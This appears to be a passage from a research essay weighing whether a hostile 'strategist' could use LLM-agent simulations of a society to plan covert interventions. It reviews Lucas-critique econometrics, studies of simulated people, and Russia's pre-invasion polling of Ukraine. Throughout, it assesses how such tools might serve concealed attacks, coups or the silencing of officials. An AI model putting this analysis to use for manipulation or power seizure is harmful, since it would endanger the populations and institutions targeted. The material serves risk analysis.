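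A related test, for "super exogeneity", first confirms that the policymaker's rule changed and then checks whether the equation describing everyone else's behavior stayed the same. If it did, people kept behaving as before under the new policy, contrary to what Lucas predicted.

### Little support in the published record

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) recorded the evidence given in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. Almost none supported the critique with data. The critique also failed their own test, which used the British public's demand for money. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of the literature, concluded that the apparent support disappeared once models with a questionable specification were discounted.

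Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, ran a more direct test with US data from 1966 to 1997. They compared a backward-looking model of the kind Lucas attacked, in which inflation and output depend on their own recent past and on interest rates, with two versions of a forward-looking model. Economists had derived the forward-looking model from the goals and expectations of households and firms to escape Lucas's critique.

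They fitted each model to the years before the 1979 change and used it to predict the years after, one quarter at a time. The backward-looking model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation and 0.94 with actual output. The better of the two forward-looking versions had correlations of 0.64 and 0.11. They also ran formal tests for breaks at the known dates of Fed changes, and found a significant break in each forward-looking version but not in the backward-looking model.

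When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, the older, backward-looking model showed one too, in 1983. Predicting one quarter ahead is also easy for a model that uses last quarter's figures, and Lucas had never denied that such models did it well.

The result is more damaging to the second view, which relies on finding parameters that a new policy won't change. Economists chose the parameters of the forward-looking models for that property, but the models were less stable than the ones they were meant to replace. Part of the problem was that the simpler version fitted the data so badly that only its constant terms could be shown to have moved. But Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, also found drift in most parameters of a modern model built up from individual goals, so a modeler can be wrong to call a preference policy-invariant.

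### Small shifts or weak tests?

The evidence may also be missing because the tests fail to detect shifts that do occur. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) ran the super-exogeneity test on data from an artificial economy, built so that the critique held and its effects were large enough to matter. In small samples, the test failed to detect them. In a companion paper, *Monetary Policy Analysis in Backward-Looking Models*, he changed the rule for money growth in an artificial economy, and the coefficients of a typical backward-looking model shifted considerably.

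Rudebusch did a similar experiment and came to the opposite conclusion about the size of the shift. He thought Lindé's artificial economy was unrealistic, so he used equations estimated on American data. In each run, the Fed followed one of its estimated early rules for 120 quarters and then a later one for another 120, and everyone understood the new rule immediately. He fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and applied the Chow test, repeating this 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules.

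When nothing has changed, a test at the usual 5% level still finds a change 5% of the time. Across the 18 combinations in which people looked ahead, Rudebusch's test found a change in a median of 6% of runs and at most 15.8%. The coefficients had barely moved, so he attributed these low rates to small shifts in behavior rather than to a weak test. The shifts were small because the Fed's rule hadn't changed much and people's behavior depended on it only loosely.

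Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, blamed the Chow test for failing to detect shifts in the coefficients. The test assumes that random errors are equally large before and after the policy change. In their simulations, the Fed's tougher rule cut the typical error in the output and inflation equations by more than half, and the larger errors of the earlier years hid the shifts. They ran 20,000 simulations, each with about as many quarters as economists have for the real episode, and compared the standard test with one that corrects for unequal errors.

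| Equation | Standard test detects the shift | Corrected test detects it | Corrected test, 150 quarters before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% | 12% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% | 78% |

For output, the standard test did worse than a random alarm that went off 5% of the time. Even the corrected test missed the shift in inflation more than half the time, unless it had far more data than the real episode provides.

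Lubik and Surico then tested actual US data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no break in output or inflation, but the corrected test found breaks in both and in the Fed's rule. The best estimates of the dates are the third quarter of 1980 for the Fed, the second quarter of 1981 for inflation and the second quarter of 1983 for output. If these dates are right, people took between nine months and nearly three years to change their behavior, which would leave a fast strategist plenty of time. I would not rely on this, because the dates come without margins of error and the Fed was not hiding anything that people had to discover.

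The two simulations disagree less than their conclusions do, because they simulate different policy changes. A central bank that raises interest rates by less than the rise in inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms as inflation rises. Rudebusch's method doesn't work with such a rule, so he raised the Fed's early response to inflation from 0.81 to 1.1. Lubik and Surico kept the early response weak, at 0.4. In their model, a weak response allows several self-fulfilling outcomes, much as officials may refuse a usurper's orders only if they expect others to refuse. The later rule allows only one outcome. When they simulated a milder change, between two rules that both respond strongly to inflation, the corrected test detected it in only 16% of runs for output and 23% for inflation. Behavior seems to shift a little when policymakers adjust a rule, and a good deal more when they change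 which expectations can be self-fulfilling.

### Why people might not adjust

Marcellino and Salmon (2001), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, offer a reason, apart from weak tests, why behavior might look stable when policy changes. People who are unsure what the government will do may prefer a rule that works tolerably under many policies, whereas Lucas assumed that they choose the best rule for the policy they face and must choose again when it changes. For example, a family might keep three months' spending in the bank and top it up whenever it runs low. It can do this without forecasting interest rates or changing its rule when the Fed gets a new chairman.

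Such habits would help a strategist, since a simulation fitted to them would stay accurate through a range of surprises. But these habits protect people only against the kinds of trouble they allow for. For example, three months' savings can help someone through a recession but are of little use if their bank account is frozen.

### Predicting a new rule from old surprises

Most economists who accept the critique try to model people's goals. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, showed that this is unnecessary under certain conditions. Central banks sometimes depart from their usual rule, either immediately or by signaling that they will later. If economists have measured how people responded to enough different departures, they can add these responses together to find the effect of a rule nobody has tried.

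Suppose that an oil shock pushes inflation 4 points above normal this year and 3 points next year if the central bank leaves interest rates alone, as its old rule requires. Past surprises show that raising rates by a point lowers inflation by half a point in the same year. Past announcements show that news of a one-point rise next year lowers inflation by half a point in both years. The bank now considers raising rates by one point for every point of excess inflation. If a is the rise this year and b the rise next year, then

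inflation this year = 4 − 0.5a − 0.5b

inflation next year = 3 − 0.5b

The new rule requires a to equal this year's excess inflation and b to equal next year's. Both equations hold when a and b are 2.

| Policy | Excess inflation this year | Excess inflation next year |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 4 | 3 |
| New rule, which people expect to last | 2 | 2 |
| Same rule, imposed by a fresh surprise each year | 2.67 | 2 |

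The last row shows an older method, which uses only the response to immediate surprises. It gets the first year wrong because it assumes people don't expect next year's rise. McKay and Wolf's method includes the new rule in people's expectations from the start, so it avoids the error Lucas described and needs no theory of what people want.

An exact answer requires measuring the effects of a separate kind of policy surprise for every future period, and economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf used two, a brief change in interest rates and a gradual one, and could closely imitate several alternative rules, but not a fixed interest rate. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, object that economists can't recover the necessary responses from the data, because there are more shocks than observed series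 when news about the future counts as a separate shock.

A hostile strategy would violate nearly all the conditions this method requires. The method would still appeal to a strategist, because it is meant to forecast the effects of new actions from records of past ones.

The most important condition is that people care only about the path of policy they expect, not the reason for it. McKay and Wolf name the main exception: when a government knows something the public doesn't, people treat each of its actions as a clue. If everyone expects a power cut to last two days, people who blame a storm will mostly wait, but people who blame an enemy may empty the shops and cash machines. Concealed hostile action always involves this kind of hidden knowledge.

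The method also assumes that doubling an action doubles its effect, and McKay and Wolf consider it unsuited to policies that change where the economy settles in the long run, such as a new inflation target. Replacing a government is a larger change than a new inflation target. Finally, the strategist would need records of cases in which people learned of a coming attack, some long before it and some shortly before, and would have to assume that the public understood the new "rule". An open campaign of pressure, such as sanctions announced in stages, comes closer to meeting these conditions than a secret one.

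### A neural network in a simulated economy

In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, can learn how an economy responds to new policies from enough data alone. They simulated the data from a standard model of output, inflation and interest rates, so they knew exactly how the economy worked. They trained a transformer on this data, then tested it on model settings that it had never seen.

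The transformer's forecasts over 50 periods closely matched the true figures, though it somewhat underestimated the most extreme peaks and drops. Tracing the effect of a single shock, such as an unexpected change in interest rates, was harder. The transformer generally got the rough size and initial direction of the effect right, but its predicted path swung too much over time, overshooting and sometimes changing sign when the true effect did not. A simple regression of the sort Lucas criticized had forecasting errors about ten times as large and usually exaggerated the shock's effect.

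After readers pointed out problems with this comparison, Gupta and Imas added a correction. The transformer had received the economy's settings and the shocks as inputs, so it didn't have to infer that policy had changed. The simulated economy was also linear, which suits ordinary regression methods and leaves little room to improve on them. In a second experiment, the transformer received only the observable series and still forecast substantially better than a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy data.

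Gupta and Imas warn that the results may not carry over to other kinds of economy or to a complete change of regime, though they doubt that economists' existing models would work after such a change either. Their transformer learned from many settings of one economy and was tested on another setting of the same economy. A strategist's simulation has to learn from a society that has had far fewer settings, and nobody can check it against the true equations. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) comes closer to reality by training a transformer on a mixture of simulated and actual data, but it tests forecasting, not a change of policy.

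The transformer's errors in the path would do most harm to feedback planning, which depends on knowing which way each correction will push.

### From interest rates to attacks

The economic evidence is fairly encouraging for a strategist whose actions go unnoticed. The Fed's change of course was public and much discussed, yet economists still argue over whether it changed the old equations enough to matter. People who adjust so little to an announced policy will probably adjust less to one they haven't detected. This supports the exception for modest interventions, at least in the stages of a plan that people don't notice.

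We can infer much less from the evidence about what happens after discovery. Most households lose little by ignoring a change in the Fed's rule, so their failure to react doesn't show how they would respond to a threat to their savings or safety. People should change their behavior more when an action matters more to them. Rudebusch's calculations are consistent with this. When he doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates in the most forward-looking version of a simple model, the range over which one coefficient moved between policies grew from 0.28 to 0.42.

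A change in interest rates also sets off only some of the reactions that an attack would. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (Castañeda and Guerrero, 2019) uses the example of a fuel tax to distinguish three ways a policy can change people's decision rules. Drivers may take the tax as a sign of hard times and save more. They may start to care about the environment. Or anger may spread among them until they organize a boycott to paralyze the economy. Tests on monetary policy mostly concern the first kind, a change in expectations.

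More data of the same kind wouldn't close this gap. Estrella and Fuhrer caution that a model that was stable through past policy changes may not be stable through future ones. Marcellino and Salmon go further, arguing that nobody can use a model to simulate a policy with an entirely new instrument, because the model doesn't include that instrument.

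## Do simulated people react to new situations as real people do?

A strategist can describe an entirely new policy tool to LLM agents in a sentence, but the agents' answers help only if real people would react the same way. Researchers have compared simulated and real people in many studies. Some studies test the simulation on situations close to the data behind it, while others test it on new experiments, new places, later dates or opponents who think ahead.

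### New questions for the same people

The easiest test is to predict answers that a real person has already given but the model hasn't seen. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, for the project that simulated 1,052 Americans. The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. An AI interviewed the participants, who then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

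| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation given the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographic facts alone, the model did barely better than guessing the most common answer, so a simulated population built only from census-style traits may predict people's answers poorly. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap to the retest. But the questions were close to the data the model had been given. In the interviews, participants had directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and given the model a basis for inferring it in about four in ten.

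The simulation did worse at predicting choices in games, such as how much money a player would share with a stranger or entrust to one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation given the interview and survey answers was off by 0.29 on average, slightly more than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' choices, but it gave the same answer for nearly everyone and contributed too much. The game results matter more to a strategist than the survey result, because a plan's success depends on what people do when they have something to lose.

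Simulated people also resemble one another too much. Their survey answers had only 70% of the real spread when the model was given demographic facts, and 87% when it was given the interview and survey answers. If an attitude follows a bell curve, about one real person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the average. The simulation would contain only about one such person in 470 with 70% of the spread, and one in 93 with 87%. Strikes and mutinies may well start with people like these, so a rehearsal could leave out most of those who would begin the resistance.

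Simulated opinion surveys have a related fault. In the Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and answered some questions almost unanimously.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a system small enough to run on a laptop with Anthropic's general-purpose models. On the kinds of opinion survey that the small system had trained on, it and Opus 5.5 each put 6.1% of answers in the wrong category. On new questions, where broad knowledge helped more than the small system's training, Opus 5.5 misplaced 3.3% of answers and the small system misplaced 4.7%.

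A digital twin is an LLM agent modeled on one particular person. The dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, collected in four waves totaling about two and a half hours. The twins predicted withheld answers to questions about common errors of judgment. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large follow-up study, reports five systematic distortions in such twins. One is that twins may hardly differ from a generic person. Park and colleagues found the same when a simulation had only demographic facts. It agreed with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, it agreed with the simulation without personal information 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time.

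Rich data can make a simulated person recognizably individual, but not an exact copy. As late as September 2026, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reported on a study in which simulated twins failed to replicate the views of the people they modeled.

### New experiments

A strategist needs to know what an action would change, so experiments are a better guide than opinion surveys. For their 2024 paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of the material in an experiment, then compared the simulated responses to estimate the effects. The 476 estimates correlated at 0.85 with the effects measured in the real experiments.

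*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between predicted and actual effects stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering results. The correlation was lower in 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, but still comparable to that of expert forecasters. The simulation systematically overestimated the size of effects.

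In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulations given demographic facts inflated the typical effect by a factor of 8.2, and those given interviews and surveys inflated it by a factor of 4.9. Yet the correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.92 for the simulations given interviews and surveys, because correlation ignores a constant exaggeration. If three messages really change 1%, 2% and 3% of minds, a simulation that predicts 5%, 10% and 15% correlates perfectly with the real results.

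A strategist choosing between messages needs only their ranking, so simulated people may already be useful for revising a plan. Deciding whether the best plan is good enough requires the size of its effect, which the simulations overstate, making every plan look stronger than it is. Simulated people can also show an effect where there is hardly one. In one of the five experiments, the real effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate was 0.23 in the simulation with demographic facts and −0.16 in the one with survey answers alone.

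Most of these experiments were also easy to predict. According to Anthis and colleagues, the 2024 study found that GPT-4's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in effects after a correction for measurement error, and ordinary people's for 84%. The study didn't report how well GPT-4 did on the experiments that people found hard to predict, where a strategist would gain most from a simulation.

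Training a model on past experiments helps it predict how people will respond in new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its predictions for completely unseen studies matched the distribution of human answers 36% better.

A language model can also forecast an experiment without simulating anyone. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics trials, nearly all randomized, and asked how large each effect would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the average effect in the other papers was used as the forecast.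 For the three newest models, the line relating results to forecasts had a slope between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would mean no exaggeration. The trials differ from those in the other studies, but this exaggeration is far less than fivefold. The models also gave wider forecast ranges for effects that were harder to predict. A strategist might therefore learn more by asking a model for its forecast than by asking a thousand simulated people what they would do.

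These results are good evidence that language models can predict how people respond to many new actions. But the participants had little reason to think that anyone was working against them. In the notation R(a, b), the experiments mostly vary the action a, not the belief b about who is behind it and why.

In statistics, an interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, as when a message works differently on people who know its purpose. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Newer models may do better, but the Lucas critique concerns an interaction, so a high score on main effects doesn't answer it.

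Ordinary checks can miss this kind of failure. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, studied programs that predict behavior from a language model's numerical encoding of a task description. Some relied on accidental patterns in the data, which standard validation methods did not detect. When the experimental conditions changed, their predictions became badly wrong or even reversed the true relationship. These programs are simpler than LLM agents, which can reason about a new condition, but a strategist who validates a simulated society only on familiar conditions runs the same risk.

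### New places and later times

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, tested a simulation against a real change in an online store. The store added new features to its faster delivery options in some parts of the United States but not others. As a result, the share of shoppers choosing same-day delivery fell by 0.60 percentage points.

The researchers created more than 17,000 simulated shoppers and showed them real past orders, with and without the new features. Without correction, these shoppers exaggerated the fall nearly sixfold, to 3.5 points. Zhang and colleagues then used the real results from 10% of the regions to adjust how much weight each simulated shopper's choices received. In the other 90%, the corrected simulation predicted a fall of 0.65 points, with a margin of 0.10, and the real fall was 0.60.

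This is a modest success. Real data from the calibration regions alone already gave a fall of 0.57 points, with a margin of 0.27, and the simulation mainly narrowed that margin. The shoppers in the other regions also met the same features in the same weeks, so the test shows that a reaction observed in one place can predict the reaction in another. A strategist could therefore try a plan in one town before using it in the rest of the country, as long as the other towns don't hear about it.

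The simulation was much worse at predicting over time. Given real data from only the first day, which showed a fall of 0.17 points, it predicted a fall of 0.24 points. That was closer to the eventual fall of 0.60 points, but still missed more than half the effect. With a full week of data, it predicted a fall of about 0.4 points.

In the conference version of their work, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the first-day prediction a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.26 points, but the true figure is far outside it. Their fuller version leaves the interval out, because researchers can resample regions but not the first day. The narrow interval shows that a simulation can be precise and wrong, since running more simulated shoppers reduces only the random error.

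The simulated shoppers didn't change over time, while real shoppers' use of same-day delivery moved by as much as 40% from its starting level. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether people were adapting to the new features or whether holidays and new customers caused the changes. If people were adapting, this is a small, commercial case of the problem Lucas described, and a simulation fitted to first reactions missed it even though the customers weren't trying to defeat anyone.

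### Opponents and groups

Strategic situations are even harder because each person has to guess what others will do. In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra. Someone who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20. Someone who expects 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. A player's request therefore suggests how many steps ahead they are thinking.

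Anthis and colleagues describe a test in which language models almost always chose 19 or 20. People's choices varied much more, with a median of 17. A strategist who rehearsed against these models would expect 19 and ask for 18, which would earn 38 points. Against a person who asks for 17, asking for 18 would earn only 18 points, while asking for 16 would earn 36. After rehearsing with the models, the strategist would underestimate how far ahead people think.

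The same review reports that GPT-4 was more trusting than people. It trusted the other player when researchers told it to, while people didn't respond to such simple instructions, so it is a poor target for rehearsing deception.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of real and simulated people in a crisis, in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with national security backgrounds, in 48 teams, to advise the US president in a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, the teams learned that a new AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and that China wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo. Three OpenAI models played the same game, each simulating whole teams.

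The teams could take 21 actions. GPT-3.5 matched the human frequency on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that a statistical test found no difference, and 48 teams may be too few to reveal one. China's posture affected the choices of the human teams and of all three models, so the simulated teams responded to what the opponent wanted.

The models were more aggressive than people after choosing de-escalation in the first move. In the second move, 65% of the human teams that had de-escalated chose aggressive actions, compared with 73% to 86% for the models.

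The simulated players also rarely disagreed. They made short statements and kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", even when the instructions asked for real discussion. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the teams' actions. Anyone planning to exploit divisions within a government would learn little from such a rehearsal. GPT-4 and GPT-4o held better discussions than GPT-3.5, and all three are now far behind the best models available, so these faults may be smaller in newer models.

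*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) studied larger groups. It used LLM agents to repeat an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors in a network. Two players who cooperate earn 7 points each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 10 and leaves the other with nothing, and two defectors earn nothing. The researchers tried nine openly available models and mostly analyzed the one whose average cooperation was closest to the human level.

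As in the human experiment, cooperation dropped in the early rounds and then leveled off. But the agents cooperated less than people did and varied less from one to another. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 points between players. Agents cooperated in 29.1% of rounds, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The agents also followed different rules. On the grid, when more of their neighbors cooperated, agents that had just defected responded in the opposite direction from people who had just defected. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought the results closer to the human ones in some respects, but the agents' rules still differed from people's.

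The agreement on averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked the best-matching model out of nine. Other models produced very different levels of cooperation in the same game. A strategist without human results for comparison wouldn't know which model to pick.

### The same outcome from different rules

Suppose that in each of two ministries, 30% of officials report suspicious orders. Let x be the share of a ministry's officials who report. In the first ministry, officials are more likely to report when their colleagues do, and each reports with probability 0.15 + 0.5x. In the second, officials tend to leave it to others, and each reports with probability 0.45 − 0.5x. Both rules give 30% when x is 30%, so nobody could distinguish the ministries by their reporting rates.

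Suppose a strategist silences a fifth of the officials in each ministry. In the first, reporting among the other officials falls from 30% to 25% because they see less of it. In the second, it rises to 32% because they notice that others have stopped. A simulation with the wrong rule would match the original 30% exactly but predict a change in the wrong direction.

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a position paper, makes this objection to LLM agents in general. It argues that the same result could come from the model repeating what its training text contains about similar situations, from the model playing the role that the prompt seems to request, or from the interaction between the agents. A match with human data doesn't show which of these occurred. The paper accepts that GPT-4 predicted experiments well, including those from after its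 training data ended, but denies that this makes a simulation a substitute for studying people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its title.

If a model has made correct forecasts, it is reasonable to trust it about similar actions, however it produces its forecasts. But when people's beliefs change, whether a forecast is right depends on how the model produced it. For example, a model that repeats accounts of past coups may predict the next one well if people behave as they did before, but it will mislead strategists if the officials involved have read the same accounts and learned from them.

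Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, add that the agents are only part of a society. What people do also depends on voting rules, enforcement, what they can afford and which news reaches them. Two simulations with identical agents can reach different outcomes because one leaves out a court or ranks news differently. More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because agents trained on narrow data can get better at imitating how people explain themselves without acting more like them when incentives change.

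Anthis and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but think that researchers can overcome them. They group the obstacles under five headings:

- Diversity: simulated people vary too little.
- Bias: they misrepresent particular groups.
- Sycophancy: they say what the user seems to want.
- Alienness: they reach humanlike answers by processes unlike a person's.
- Generalization: they become inaccurate in unfamiliar conditions.

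For the first three problems, the review recommends long interviews, training on behavioral data and asking the model to predict as an outside expert instead of playing the person. It treats alienness and generalization as more fundamental problems that more capable models, better theories and repeated testing may reduce. Some evidence supports this. Training a model on psychology experiments produced Centaur, whose internal patterns predicted human brain scans more consistently than the original model's did.

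In July 2025, Anthis expected that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements (Stanford University, 2025). Progress since then has differed across the problems that the review distinguished. Interviews and surveys have roughly halved several distortions in diversity and bias, but there has been less progress on the obstacles that matter most to the Lucas critique. Opus 5.5 still behaved too rationally in economic games, the 2026 cooperation study still found rules unlike people's, and nobody has shown that simulated people keep up with real ones as they adapt.

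### Telling people that someone is manipulating them

A more direct test would change only what people believe. Researchers would show real people and LLM agents the same persuasive messages, for example asking them to sign a petition. Half of each group would learn that an organization had used a simulation of people like them to choose the messages. The question is whether this knowledge changes the agents' behavior as much as it changes people's:

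error = [Rₛ(a, b₁) − Rₛ(a, b₀)] − [Rₕ(a, b₁) − Rₕ(a, b₀)]

s stands for simulated people, h for humans, b₀ for the beliefs of those who don't know, and b₁ for those of people who do. Suppose the results were as follows.

| | Sign without knowing | Sign after learning of the manipulation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 35% | −25 points |
| Simulated people | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

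This simulation would get a perfect score on an ordinary accuracy test, which uses only the first column of figures, but the direct test shows that it misses 20 of the 25 points of change. A university could easily afford the experiment, since 1,000 people in each half of the human group would be enough to give a margin of error of about four points on the human change.

The researchers should also ask participants what they believe. An LLM agent tends to accept whatever its prompt states, while a person may not believe the warning, or may have suspected manipulation all along. If the agents and the people hold different beliefs, the error is in the forecast of b₁. If they hold the same beliefs but act differently, the error is in R. Repeating the questions a week later would show whether people's suspicion grows or fades. The researchers should also record the simulated answers before collecting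 the human ones, so that the human results can't have influenced the model's answers.

None of the experiments described above did this, though others in this fast-growing literature may have. The closest work is *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which turned 15 studies of real people into 30 tests. One test covers whether people restrict access to their information after an unintended audience has seen it, and another whether they visit their privacy settings after seeing personalized advertisements. In both, people react to learning that someone has been watching, which is close to discovering a manipulation.

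Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 points out of 100 over all the tests, and newer or larger models didn't reliably do better. These scores are less impressive than they look, because in the 11 tests of behavior a simulation scores 50 if the change of situation has no effect. Some combinations of model and instructions scored above 95, but the formula gives higher scores to larger effects in the right direction without comparing their size with the human effect. A score of 95 means that the behavior was about 63 times as common in one situation as in the other, which could be a severe exaggeration like those in the simulated experiments and the online store.

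Even a good result on the direct test would cover only mild cases. A person who signs fewer petitions after a warning risks nothing, and no ethics board would let researchers raise the stakes by convincing people that someone was seizing their government. Evidence about higher-stakes cases has to come from past attacks and manipulations.

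## What have people and governments done on noticing an attack or manipulation?

Ukraine's response to Russia's 2022 invasion is unusually well documented, because Russia had polled Ukrainians for years and some of the polls later became public.

### Russia's polling of Ukraine

The FSB, Russia's main security service, had survey data on Ukrainian society going back to 2006. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, saw surveys that the FSB had commissioned in February 2022. It described them in *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes* on February 25, the day after the invasion began. The Ukrainians surveyed worried about prices and had little faith in politics. Only 27% trusted the presidency and 11% trusted parliament. The army was the main exception, with 68% support. Forty percent said they wouldn't defend the country, and around half of those said they would "adapt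 and survive".

The invasion plan fitted these numbers. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the plan from captured orders. Russian forces had ten days to defeat the Ukrainian army and remove the government. They would then use control of heating, electricity and money to keep an apathetic majority compliant. The planners assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 extra troops. The FSB also held wargames with airborne troops to practice killing or capturing people on its lists. The planners used their surveys as a guide to what people would do next, much as a modeler uses calibration data, though nothing in this account suggests that anyone built a simulated society of Ukraine.

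The FSB was confident in the result. In the Washington Post investigation *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*, Miller and Belton (2022) report that FSB officers told informants in Kyiv to leave town and leave their keys so that the officers could use their apartments. The officers never moved in. President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in the capital, and the Russian troops outside it withdrew after about five weeks.

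### How far opinion moved, and how fast

Rating Group's *National Poll* (2022) surveyed 1,200 Ukrainians by telephone on March 1, five days into the invasion. Two weeks earlier, the company had asked about Ukraine's chances of repelling a Russian attack, in a poll that Interfax covered in *Total of 64% of Ukrainians confident Ukraine can repel Russian attack* (2022). The University of Colorado Boulder (2023) and the University of Oxford published longer comparisons on NATO membership and concessions to Russia.

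| | Before the invasion | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that Ukraine could repel an attack | 64% (February 16–17, 2022) | 88% (March 1, 2022) |
| Ready to defend the country with weapons | 59% (2020) | 80% (March 1, 2022) |
| In favor of joining NATO | 44% (2019) | 77% (October 2022) |
| Against any concessions to Russia | 43% (February 2022) | 78% (May 2022) |

The first row is the best evidence on speed because one company took both measurements within two weeks. The third row suggests that the change lasted, since Rating Group had already found 76% in favor of joining NATO on March 1, almost the same share as the other researchers found in October. In Leeper and Zha's simulation, the public returned to its old beliefs after a brief burst of monetary expansion, but Ukrainians had no reason to return to theirs while the invasion continued.

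Opinion of the president changed most. Only 27% had trusted the presidency in the FSB's survey, but on March 1, 93% supported Zelensky's actions. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the 66-point gap overstates the change, but some of it must be real. The change also hurt the plan at its weakest point, because the planners had counted on Ukrainians not missing their leaders.

Wartime polls miss many people who have fled, and someone who doesn't intend to fight may not want to tell a stranger so. The Oxford researchers surveyed only central and western regions that the war had affected less. People's reports of what they were doing are a little more informative than their reports of what they were ready to do. Before the invasion, the Democratic Initiatives Foundation's *No to Russia's Aggression* (2022) found that 14% would join volunteer forces, another 8% were ready to serve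 in the army and 25% would offer other help. Two weeks into the war, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Some 80% of Ukrainians help to defend Ukraine* (2022), 10% said they belonged to the territorial defense, 39% were helping as volunteers and 37% were giving money.

Even the 10% is hard to believe, because it would be some three million people, and Ukraine did not have enough equipment even for a much smaller number. But the pre-war answers were a reasonable guide to how many people would try to fight, though a much poorer one to how many would help those who did.

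### Had the planners ignored good data?

The polls that Miller and Belton obtained suggest a different explanation for Russia's mistake. In April 2021, a firm with close ties to the FSB asked Ukrainians how they would regard a further Russian advance; 84% said it would be an occupation and 2% a liberation. In late January 2022, 48% said they were ready to defend the country. Similar figures were public. The Kyiv Independent reported in December 2021 that a third of Ukrainians would resist with arms. By February the figure was 37.3%, according to *Putin, connecting people. Now most Ukrainians are ready for armed resistance*, an article on the Ukrainian site Texty.

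So the forecast was wrong before anyone's behavior changed. If the planners expected almost nobody to fight, their expectation was nearly 48 points below the January poll, which was another 32 points below the 80% of March 1. The first gap is a failure to read the data, and only the second is the kind of error Lucas described. The split is rough, because the questions differ and the planners probably expected some resistance. Still, Ukraine supports the first view less than it initially seems to.

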